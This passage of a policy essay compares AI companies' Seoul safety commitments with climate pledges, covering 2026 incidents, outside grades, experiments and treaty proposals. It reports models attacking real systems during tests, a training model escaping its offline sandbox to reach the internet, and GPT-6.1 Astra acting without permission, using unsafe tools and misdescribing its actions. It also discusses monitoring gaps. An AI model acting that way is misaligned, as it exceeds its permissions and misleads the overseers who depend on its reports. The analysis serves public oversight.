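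Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, read the definition the same way but saw a possible defense for the company. OpenAI's definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question when Nolan asked. In August it announced that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but it did not explain why the attack fell short of Critical.

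The critics have a stronger case on safeguards. OpenAI could hardly use its February defence again, because the models had acted independently for days. On 18 August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. It later argued that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack, but the attack happened during an internal test. The remaining dispute is whether such a test counts as the large-scale internal use that triggers the framework's rule.

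Companies can avoid such disputes by promising less. Meta's 2025 framework promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", so the company could answer almost any complaint by saying that stronger protection was not feasible or practicable.

Anthropic, by contrast, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 just before the law took effect, according to Gallagher. This framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A company with two frameworks could break the more ambitious one without breaking the law. Anthropic may understandably have wanted to keep prosecutors from enforcing a policy it revises often, but as a result California enforces only the weaker framework.

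### What stopped models in 2026

In Seoul the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks within their thresholds. No signatory has publicly abandoned a model for this reason. But companies stopped or delayed a good deal of work in 2026, and the table shows how often their published thresholds were the cause.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Main cause | Did a published threshold require it? |
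| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | US government suspends Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | National security concerns | No, an export-control order did |
| July and August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Attack on Hugging Face | No |
| July and August | Anthropic stops outside cyber tests and pauses some training | Break-ins by its own models | No |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that lacks stricter controls | Possible Critical rating | Largely |
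| Until 28 August | OpenAI holds back its largest training run | The attack and the possible rating | In part |
| September | OpenAI limits access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities | Critical rating | It required safeguards, and OpenAI chose this one |
| Late September | OpenAI stops much of the work on its strongest models | A model in training reached the internet | No |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on obedience and honesty | None that OpenAI named |
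| November | Anthropic postpones its next model | Its leaders' decision | No |

Astra is the clearest example of a threshold leading a company to act. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the model might be Critical. It also said that OpenAI had paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools, and promised to involve government agencies in testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

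It is less clear whether OpenAI fully kept its promise to halt development at Critical. On 18 August the company was still defining and introducing new security rules while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI could answer that the duty to halt applies only to a model that has reached Critical, and that it concluded only on 1 September that Astra had. A stricter company might have stopped all development as soon as it suspected that the model had reached Critical.

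It is also hard to separate the effect of Astra's rating from that of the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra took no part. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. In August OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the rating and the attack. On 1 September it linked the two-week pause to the attack alone and said it had held back larger runs for longer, until it had set a stricter security standard for their training environment. OpenAI would probably have paused some training even if its framework had contained no thresholds.

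OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company told Axios that the changes were not simply a reaction to the attack (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It would prefer to present them as foresight, but the sequence of events gives some support to both foresight and reaction as explanations.

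When Astra went on sale in September, OpenAI restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people doing defensive security work. The other safeguards affected ordinary customers too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI accepted a worse product in the short term to meet its own standard. But the Critical rating did not keep models off the market for long, since OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber with the same rating in November.

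OpenAI supported its decision with its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests that used known tricks for getting past safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a target's software suppliers. Both sets of results may be right, since the tests were different, but OpenAI's figures alone would have given customers a more favourable picture.

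The largest pause followed another escape. On 20 September a research model in training, which was supposed to work offline, exploited a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reported. OpenAI had announced in August that staff should pause any activity that triggers a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this alert counted as serious, the company stopped the run about two hours late.

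OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools, until it had better protections. This went much further than the pause over Astra's Critical rating, although no model had crossed a new threshold. OpenAI's thresholds measure what a model can do, while the September incident exposed a weakness in the environment that contained the model.

Eight days after the escape, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Training had also involved a trade-off, because making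 a model more persistent with hard tasks can make it more willing to exceed its instructions.

Jain did not name a threshold in the framework. The framework may have played an indirect part, since OpenAI had decided that a model with Astra's cyber abilities needed a very high standard of obedience as one of its safeguards. But the same faults would put off many customers, who don't want software that misreports its own work. The decision was also easier for OpenAI because it had added two other models to its range the week before and planned to release more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

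After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic discovered that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had stopped cyber tests by outside organisations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its policy promised a delay only in certain competitive situations, and the company did not claim to be in one.

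Governments can also stop a model. In June, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, and it later imposed similar restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had already added safeguards to Fable 5 and judged it fit for release. The government disagreed and could enforce its view, a power no one had under the Seoul commitments.

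### Grades from outside reviewers

Individual cases are a poor guide to a company's usual conduct, and two groups of researchers have tried to measure it more broadly. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index used 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Outside reviewers, who could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, gave letter grades in six areas, although not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the six results.

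| Company | Seoul signatory? | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Score out of 4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | 0.47 |
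| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI's grade is a C+ in one place in FLI's text but a C in its table. The C fits the scale, since a C+ is worth 2.3.

No company scored above C+, and signing the Seoul commitments only weakly predicts a company's grade. Alibaba never signed, but it scored almost the same as Z.ai and higher than xAI and Mistral, all of which did. The top three companies have all published frameworks, but they were already known for safety research before the Seoul summit, so the grades can't show that the commitments made them more careful.

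Of the eight companies in both editions, four received a lower grade in the later one and only Meta received a higher grade. Part of the decline may come from FLI adding two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, which gave the reviewers new reasons to mark companies down.

The grades also do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, because only one of the 37 indicators directly covers them. A company could keep every Seoul promise and still score badly on privacy or military work. Mistral argued to Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers decide how to use the models and can add their own safeguards. This may explain some of Mistral's poor result, but not its failure to publish a framework.

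The second attempt concerns eight older voluntary commitments, which the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023. They included testing models before release, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Sixteen companies eventually signed, ten of which also signed the Seoul commitments. Researchers later scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed about each promise, and the average score was 52%.

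Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI performed best, each scoring at least 60%. All six met the Seoul deadline and were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to do better. The researchers could not tell whether joining made companies more careful or whether careful companies were more likely to join.

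Results varied widely between promises. On six of the eight, at least one company scored 100%, but on five, at least one scored zero. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on it.

### What outsiders cannot see

A low score for protecting weights may reflect secrecy more than carelessness, because describing defences in detail could help thieves get past them. FLI avoided this problem by leaving out how much companies spend on protecting their weights. It also had to assume that companies' official reports were true, which it called a significant limitation given the stakes.

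Companies also disclose little about their internal use of models. Of the nine companies that FLI examined, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its own use of a model. It reported that the testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI's staff could have been working with a dangerous model for some time before any outsider had finished checking it. The other companies' disclosures don't show whether they do better or worse.

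Outsiders also cannot count the decisions that companies keep private. One company may have dropped a project because it came too close to a threshold, and another may have ignored a worrying test result, without leaving any public trace. The known cases therefore probably underestimate both the successes and the failures. This is less of a problem for climate pledges, because figures for fuel use are usually public.

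Companies also have a motive to find that a model falls below a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities, Gallagher reports. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. To check that, an outsider would need to see the borderline test results and staff arguments about them, and companies rarely publish either in full.

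## Why anyone keeps a pledge that nobody can enforce

Neither the Paris Agreement nor the Seoul commitments penalise those who break their pledges, so supporters of both count on softer pressures, such as embarrassment, voters and the example of others. Researchers have studied how well these pressures work on climate pledges, using laboratory games, mathematical models, surveys and interviews. Reviewing pledges seems to raise what people promise more reliably than what they deliver, and criticism works best on governments that already care. Applying this to AI companies takes some guesswork, because nearly all the research concerns governments.

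### Students who graded one another

In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had 195 students in Magdeburg play a game in groups of five. Each player received 5 black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool, whatever its colour, paid each player 5 cents. If the group put in 50 chips or fewer, every player lost €20, the game's equivalent of a climate catastrophe. Beyond 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily to zero at 100 chips, the most a group could give.

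The group had only 25 black chips, so it could not avoid the danger without also giving up red chips, which were worth €1 each. Each chip contributed past the fiftieth cut the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, which was worth 40 cents to each player. A player who gave up a red chip at that stage got about 45 cents back, while the group gained €2.25. Each player also had €19 that could not go into the pool. Including that money, each would go home with €24 if everyone gave everything and €14.50 if everyone gave nothing.

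The players first chose a target for the group. Each then announced a non-binding pledge, and they gave their chips over two rounds. In three versions of the game, the players also graded one another on the 1-to-6 scale used in German schools, after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end, depending on the version. The grades had no effect on anyone's money. A fourth version had no grading.

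In every version, the average pledge was below the group's target and the average contribution was below the pledge. Players who knew they would be graded, either after the pledges or at the end, proposed targets about 13 chips higher than ungraded players did. Grading affected contributions only indirectly, since higher targets led to higher pledges, and higher pledges made players expect more of one another.

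Groups graded at the end did best, giving 19% more than ungraded groups, which lowered the average chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. But each version had only about ten groups, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

Players gave about 0.8 of a chip more for each extra chip they expected the others to give on average. The 11 most successful groups had almost no free riders (players who gave five chips or fewer in the first round). The six groups that made catastrophe certain had an average of 1.7 free riders, and the more cooperative players in such groups cut their contributions in the second round.

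Low pledges predicted low contributions, but players who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes almost nothing. Safety frameworks may be similar. A company with no rule for halting development probably won't halt, while one that has such a rule may or may not follow it.

Players in this game could see exactly what everyone had given, and they pledged only chips. Governments have less information about one another, and AI companies have less still, so review may work worse outside the laboratory. On the other hand, the players were strangers with no voters, journalists or future dealings to worry about. In *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) also found that pledge and review did not improve cooperation in the laboratory, although they thought it could act as a safeguard.

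### Why broad agreements tend to be shallow

*Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018), by the economist Bård Harstad, models self-interested countries that each write their own pledge but must all accept the complete set. A country that rejects the set delays the agreement for everyone. If a country doesn't know how much delay the others will tolerate, it has a reason to offer more than the selfish minimum, because a larger offer makes rejection less likely. Each pledge therefore gives some weight to the other countries' interests, but the weights differ from pledge to pledge and the outcome is inefficient.

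How much a country cuts depends partly on the weight it gives to benefits abroad. Suppose there are five identical countries, and each unit of emissions that one of them cuts is worth 1 to every country, including itself. The first unit costs that country 1 to cut, the second costs 2, and so on. A country that cares only about itself cuts one unit. If it counted the benefits to the other four in full, it would cut five. If it gave those benefits a quarter of the weight it gives its own, it would cut 1 + 4 × ¼ = 2 units.

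Countries are more willing to join an agreement that asks less of them. Harstad therefore describes the Kyoto Protocol as deep but narrow and the Paris Agreement as broad but shallow. He also argues that this prediction can explain why the Paris emission cuts, unlike Kyoto's, did not have to be legally binding. A laboratory test of a simplified version of his model gave better results than the theory predicted. Players achieved more under pledge and review in every setting, perhaps because it let cooperative players find out, without risking much, whether their partners were cooperative too.

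Economists disagree about whether wider participation is worth weaker commitments. *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements* (Eichner and Schopf, 2021) compares the two designs in a related model. It finds that in a large set of economies, the Kyoto design leaves some countries better off and none worse off, even though fewer countries join. Wide participation may matter more for AI, where one careless developer can undo the caution of the rest, but twenty weak promises would not stop that developer.

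### How criticism from abroad affects voters

*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) tested whether foreign criticism could turn voters against a government that broke its climate pledge. In autumn 2018, 2,884 American adults were asked to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut its emissions by 25%. Some read that the government then passed no new laws, others that its laws cut emissions by 5%, and others that it made the full cut. Half also read that many countries had said the US should be ashamed of itself.

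| What the government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, a government that had delivered a fifth of its promise would gain only nine points in popularity by delivering the rest. If other countries criticised it only when it fell short, it would gain about 30 points by delivering the rest. Criticism made little difference when the government did nothing, probably because most people already disapproved.

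In a follow-up, the government lost 8 points after criticism instead of 22 if it admitted that its critics were right and promised to do more. Defiance reduced the loss only to 16 points. Whether the critics were American allies made little difference, but Democrats responded more to criticism than Republicans did.

Participants read about the criticism in the survey, but in real life many voters would never hear of it. The experiment also measured only Americans' opinions of an imaginary government. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which public support for emissions policies was much higher when the US had joined the Paris Agreement, although the US target was voluntary. So a pledge may affect domestic politics even without foreign critics.

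People who work on climate policy are fairly hopeful that shaming countries can work. Dannenberg, the political scientist David Victor and two colleagues surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 77% agreed with using the Paris Agreement's transparency rules to compare countries' efforts, and 57% expected naming and shaming to substantially affect their own country's performance. Those who expected the most from it tended to come from democracies with strong institutions and ambitious climate pledges. Shaming probably works least well in countries without strong democratic institutions, such as China.

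The respondents wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the UN to do the shaming. Emily Carlton, one of the researchers, pointed out that they don't, and that campaign groups and the media are better at it. Campaign groups such as the Midas Project and FLI already criticise AI companies.

### Ambitious pledges and believable ones

In *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) found that the countries with the boldest pledges also had the most believable ones. They were testing whether governments could win praise for bold pledges that they never intend to keep. They asked more than 800 experts to rate how ambitious countries' pledges were, relative to economic strength, and how credible they were. The quality of a country's political institutions explained the most about its credibility, while the costs and benefits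 of cutting emissions explained very little.

Europe came first on both measures. The United States and Brazil came last on credibility, according to Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, which adds that the survey ended in 2020, during Trump's first term. These ratings are insiders' predictions, so they can't show that anyone kept a pledge. An expert who admires a government may also rate it highly on everything. The researchers acknowledged in Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate* that insiders can be overconfident and may have reasons to flatter their own country, and said they had promised strict anonymity to limit this.

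*Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges* (Fransen and Meckling, 2026) draws on interviews with 40 policymakers and experts who helped design NDCs. A wish for status or climate finance pushed pledges up, but fear of missing the target pushed them down. Countries with good institutions may still be able to promise more and be believed, while any government, whatever its institutions, promises less when it worries about failing.

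Leaders of the least democratic countries in the study worried more about credibility, which surprised the researchers. One explanation was that these leaders expected to still be in power when the target came due. An interviewee from a democracy imagined a president thinking about 2030: "I'm not going to be held accountable if it doesn't work". Some governments also used pledges to constrain their successors. Costa Rican officials expected the next administration to want a different climate policy, so they registered their commitments internationally to protect them.

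AI companies' promises come due within months, so the executives who make them will usually still be in charge. That should make the executives careful about what they promise, and several companies have protected their credibility by loosening a promise before they had to break it.

### Leaving the Paris Agreement

Article 28 of the Paris Agreement lets any government leave, but it must wait three years after the treaty takes effect for it before giving notice. Its exit takes effect a year after the UN receives the notice. A country that leaves the UNFCCC, the parent treaty, also leaves the Paris Agreement, and neither route carries a penalty.

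Trump announced the first American withdrawal in June 2017. The Paris Agreement bars countries from giving notice of withdrawal in the first three years after it enters into force for them, so he had to wait until 4 November 2019. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. Biden brought it back in February 2021, after less than four months outside. The three-year wait no longer applied when Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. That month he also ordered the United States to leave the UNFCCC. A future president would have to rejoin the UNFCCC before rejoining the Paris Agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the UNFCCC would need a new Senate vote.

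No other government left the Paris Agreement after the first American withdrawal, and a group of American states promised to pursue its goals anyway. Almost all of the 167 new pledges filed by November 2026 came after Trump ordered the second withdrawal. Most governments evidently did not see the American exit as a reason to abandon the process, though it may have reduced what some were willing to offer.

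The withdrawals still did damage. In 2017 Trump stopped paying into the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt, leaving $2 billion of a $3 billion American promise unpaid. Countries whose pledges depend partly on foreign money can cite losses like this when they deliver only the unconditional part. No one penalized the United States for leaving.

The Seoul commitments don't require companies to give notice before they drop a safeguard, and a notice period might be worth adding. With 90 days' warning, a company's staff, rivals and government would have time to object. California requires companies to explain such a change only after they make it.

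### Which pressures reach a company

A company has no voters, so criticism has to influence it in other ways. Taebi and Safari (2017), in *On Effectiveness and Legitimacy of ‘Shaming’ as a Strategy*, argue that shaming multinational companies into voluntary emission cuts is easiest to justify where the law imposes no duty and where shaming would work. The evidence on whether it works on AI companies is mixed.

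Staff have the most leverage, because few people can build frontier models and rivals want to hire them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and staff protest did not restore it. Employees don't always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. Many employees own shares, so a long delay costs them money.

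Customers care about some kinds of safety, such as obedience and honesty, where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. But the victims of a biological weapon would mostly not be customers of the company whose model helped make it. Customers also dislike filters that block legitimate work, so their influence can either strengthen or weaken a company's safeguards.

Investors mostly want growth, though they would also lose if a disaster led to lawsuits or a ban. They have one useful power, since a company that misleads them in a share offering can face legal action. This may be why Anthropic disclosed in its filing, rather than in its system card, that it considered its threshold for automating AI research met.

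Home governments can do more than any of these groups, as the United States showed when it suspended Fable 5. But governments act for their own reasons, usually national security, and may prefer a fast domestic industry to a careful one.

Companies can also restrain themselves for fear of new laws. This motive is strongest while legislators are undecided, and half-measures may satisfy it. Tingley and Tomz cite experiments in which corporations earned goodwill from citizens, campaign groups and politicians by taking partial steps on the environment. They also cite research showing that criticism from campaign groups can reduce that goodwill. Most Seoul signatories with a framework have taken only partial steps, so critics could achieve the most by pressing these companies. A company that admits a failure and promises to improve, as OpenAI did over its monitoring in August 2026, can probably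 recover some of its standing, as the apologetic government did in the survey.

The eight signatories without a framework have felt little of this pressure, perhaps because few of their customers know that a promise exists.

Pledges are also easier to keep when they serve another purpose. Experts in developing countries told Victor and his colleagues that their governments kept climate pledges largely to reduce air pollution and promote growth, according to APSIA, an association of schools of international affairs. An AI company likewise has its own reasons to guard its model weights against thieves, but far fewer to withhold a profitable model.

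### Two developers and one dangerous model each

An invented example shows how much depends on the form of the promise. Suppose developers A and B have each built a model that has reached a threshold, and neither has finished its safeguards. Each can release the model now or hold it back. If both hold back, they share the market and each earns 6, say in billions of dollars. A company that releases alone takes 4 from its rival. Every unsafe release also costs both companies 2 in expected damage from accidents, lawsuits and hasty legislation. A's earnings are then:

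| | B holds back | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 6 | 6 − 4 − 2 = 0 |
| A releases | 6 + 4 − 2 = 8 | 6 − 2 − 2 = 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns 2 more by releasing. B is in the same position, so both release and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had held back. The students with the red chips had a similar problem.

Now suppose a company that breaks a public promise loses 4, because staff leave, customers go elsewhere and regulators stop trusting it. This exceeds the 2 it gains by releasing, so in principle a promise can work.

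Suppose A makes an unconditional pledge to hold back regardless of what B does, and keeps it because A would lose more than it gained by breaking it. If B makes the same pledge, both earn 6. If B makes no pledge, it releases and earns 8 while A earns 0. B therefore prefers not to pledge, and A wouldn't pledge either if it foresaw this.

*A pledge that depends on the rival's conduct.* A promises to hold back as long as B does, and incurs the penalty of 4 only if it releases while B is holding back. If both companies make this promise and trust each other, both earn 6. If B releases anyway, A can follow and earn 2, the same as with no pledge. So A risks much less with this promise than with the unconditional one, but it has to believe that B will hold back. If A puts the probability of that at *p*, its expected penalty for releasing is 4*p*, so it holds back only if *p* is above one half.

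*A conditional pledge that nobody can verify.* Suppose the condition is whether B has adequate safeguards on a model that it uses only internally. A can release its own model and claim that B was careless. If outsiders expose a false claim with probability *q*, A holds back only when

4 × *p* × *q* > 2.

Suppose A is 80% confident that B is holding back. If outsiders always catch a false claim, A loses 3.2 on average by breaking the pledge, so it holds back. If they catch only half of false claims, the average loss falls to 1.6, so A releases. Secrecy also makes A less sure that B is holding back, which lowers *p*.

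A competitor clause can therefore support restraint, because it removes the fear of being the only one to hold back. It works best when the company must hold back until a specified public event occurs. OpenAI's clause comes fairly close, since it applies after a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic's promise to delay alongside careful competitors takes effect only when there is strong evidence that they are careful. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, OpenAI's clause still requires it to keep its safeguards, but Anthropic's promise leaves it free to go ahead.

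The clause becomes an excuse when the company alone judges its rivals, or when two companies cite each other and neither has a reason to restore its safeguards first. Climate diplomats faced a milder form of this problem. Before the Copenhagen conference, the European Union promised to cut emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never formally moved to 30%, and other governments could always dispute what counted as comparable.

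The ability to respond quickly also helps. If A could match B's release within a month, B would earn 8 for one month of the year and 2 for the other eleven, an average of 2.5, well below the 6 it could earn by holding back. But A can respond that quickly only if it has a model ready, so it must have kept developing one. The Seoul promise covers development as well as release, and a company that stops development gives up this threat.

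These sums count only the companies' own losses. For the public, A's restraint can be worthwhile even when B releases, if each unsafe model adds its own chance of disaster. That is plausible for models that might escape human control, but less so for misuse, since A's restraint protects fewer people once B's model is available. Anthropic's case for limiting its pause pledge is therefore stronger for misuse than for loss of control, but the limiting clause covers every danger.

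### Proposals for an AI version of the Paris Agreement

In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Ana Palacio (2026), a former Spanish foreign minister, wants governments to copy the Paris Agreement's voluntary commitments, regular updates and mutual pressure, and to add what it lacks. She proposes common definitions of frontier models, mandatory incident reports, shared evaluation standards and independent testing of dangerous systems. She also wants political bodies that can impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments, and borrows the emphasis on verification from nuclear non-proliferation agreements.

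The example of the two developers supports her on verification, since a conditional promise is worth little if nobody can check the condition. Consequences for breaking a pledge would be harder to secure. Governments accepted the Paris Agreement partly because it had none, and Harstad's work suggests that a more demanding agreement would attract fewer members. An AI agreement could survive without most countries, but probably not without the United States or China.

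Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more doubtful about the model, though it says a broad agreement could be a symbol of diplomacy. It points out that governments may set weak targets because they expect no consequences, and may avoid criticising others for fear of exposing their own failures. It also doubts that the United States and China will restrain themselves as readily on AI as on climate, because each sees AI as a source of strategic power. It reports that most experts who make the comparison would rather copy the IPCC than the treaty. But governments already have the International AI Safety Report, and getting anyone to respond to its findings is harder than producing it.

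Others think the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a better precedent than climate diplomacy. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join. Barrett and Dannenberg, who doubted that review alone would change free riders' behaviour, recommended agreements of this kind on particular gases and industries, alongside the Paris Agreement. For AI, the equivalent might be to deny advanced chips or access to large markets to developers in countries that refuse to join.

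The evidence for trade measures is mixed. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) found that linking trade to a shared goal can help or hurt, depending on how the gains from trade compare with the gains from the goal. Among climate experts surveyed by Dannenberg's group, those from rich countries with strong institutions, especially in Europe, were the most likely to consider trade measures legitimate, while others saw them as a threat to cooperation.

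The Montreal negotiators also had an easier problem. A few companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals and could develop substitutes, whereas frontier developers have no safe substitute to sell. The United States also already restricts sales of advanced chips to China for strategic reasons. A threat to withhold chips works only if joining an agreement would restore the supply, and the United States may not be willing to offer that.

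In their Brookings article, Victor and his colleagues suggest starting smaller, with clubs of motivated governments and companies that review one another's pledges in depth. Membership would be open to those whose institutions can deliver what they pledge. Frontier developers could do this now, and a handful of companies could learn much more about one another than 195 governments can. But members would need something to lose by leaving. Outsiders to a climate club still benefit from cleaner air, whereas an AI club could reserve shared safety research or warnings about new attacks for its members, though withholding those would make the outsiders more dangerous.

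The most demanding proposals would regulate developers according to how much computing power they use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that requires strict oversight above a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine the models and the company's security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

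Computation can be measured, unlike "meaningful help" with a weapon. It also depends on chips that only a few companies make, so inspectors know where to look. But Scholefield and colleagues found little agreement on what the threshold should be. The proposals they reviewed start oversight at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ calculations, and one would prohibit development above 2.5 × 10²⁵. That limit is a quarter of the level at which California's law begins to apply, so it would probably ban models already on sale.

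Inspectors could use a computing threshold to decide which models to examine, but not to determine which ones are dangerous. They would still have to rely on tests that the UK's AI safety institute said could not certify a model as safe. They would be as uncertain as companies are now, but they would not profit from a release.

Such a treaty would come closest to making the promises in the two-developer example dependable, because each company could count on the auditors to stop its rival. It would also require the most from governments, and none has yet offered to let a foreign institute halt a model built by one of its own companies.
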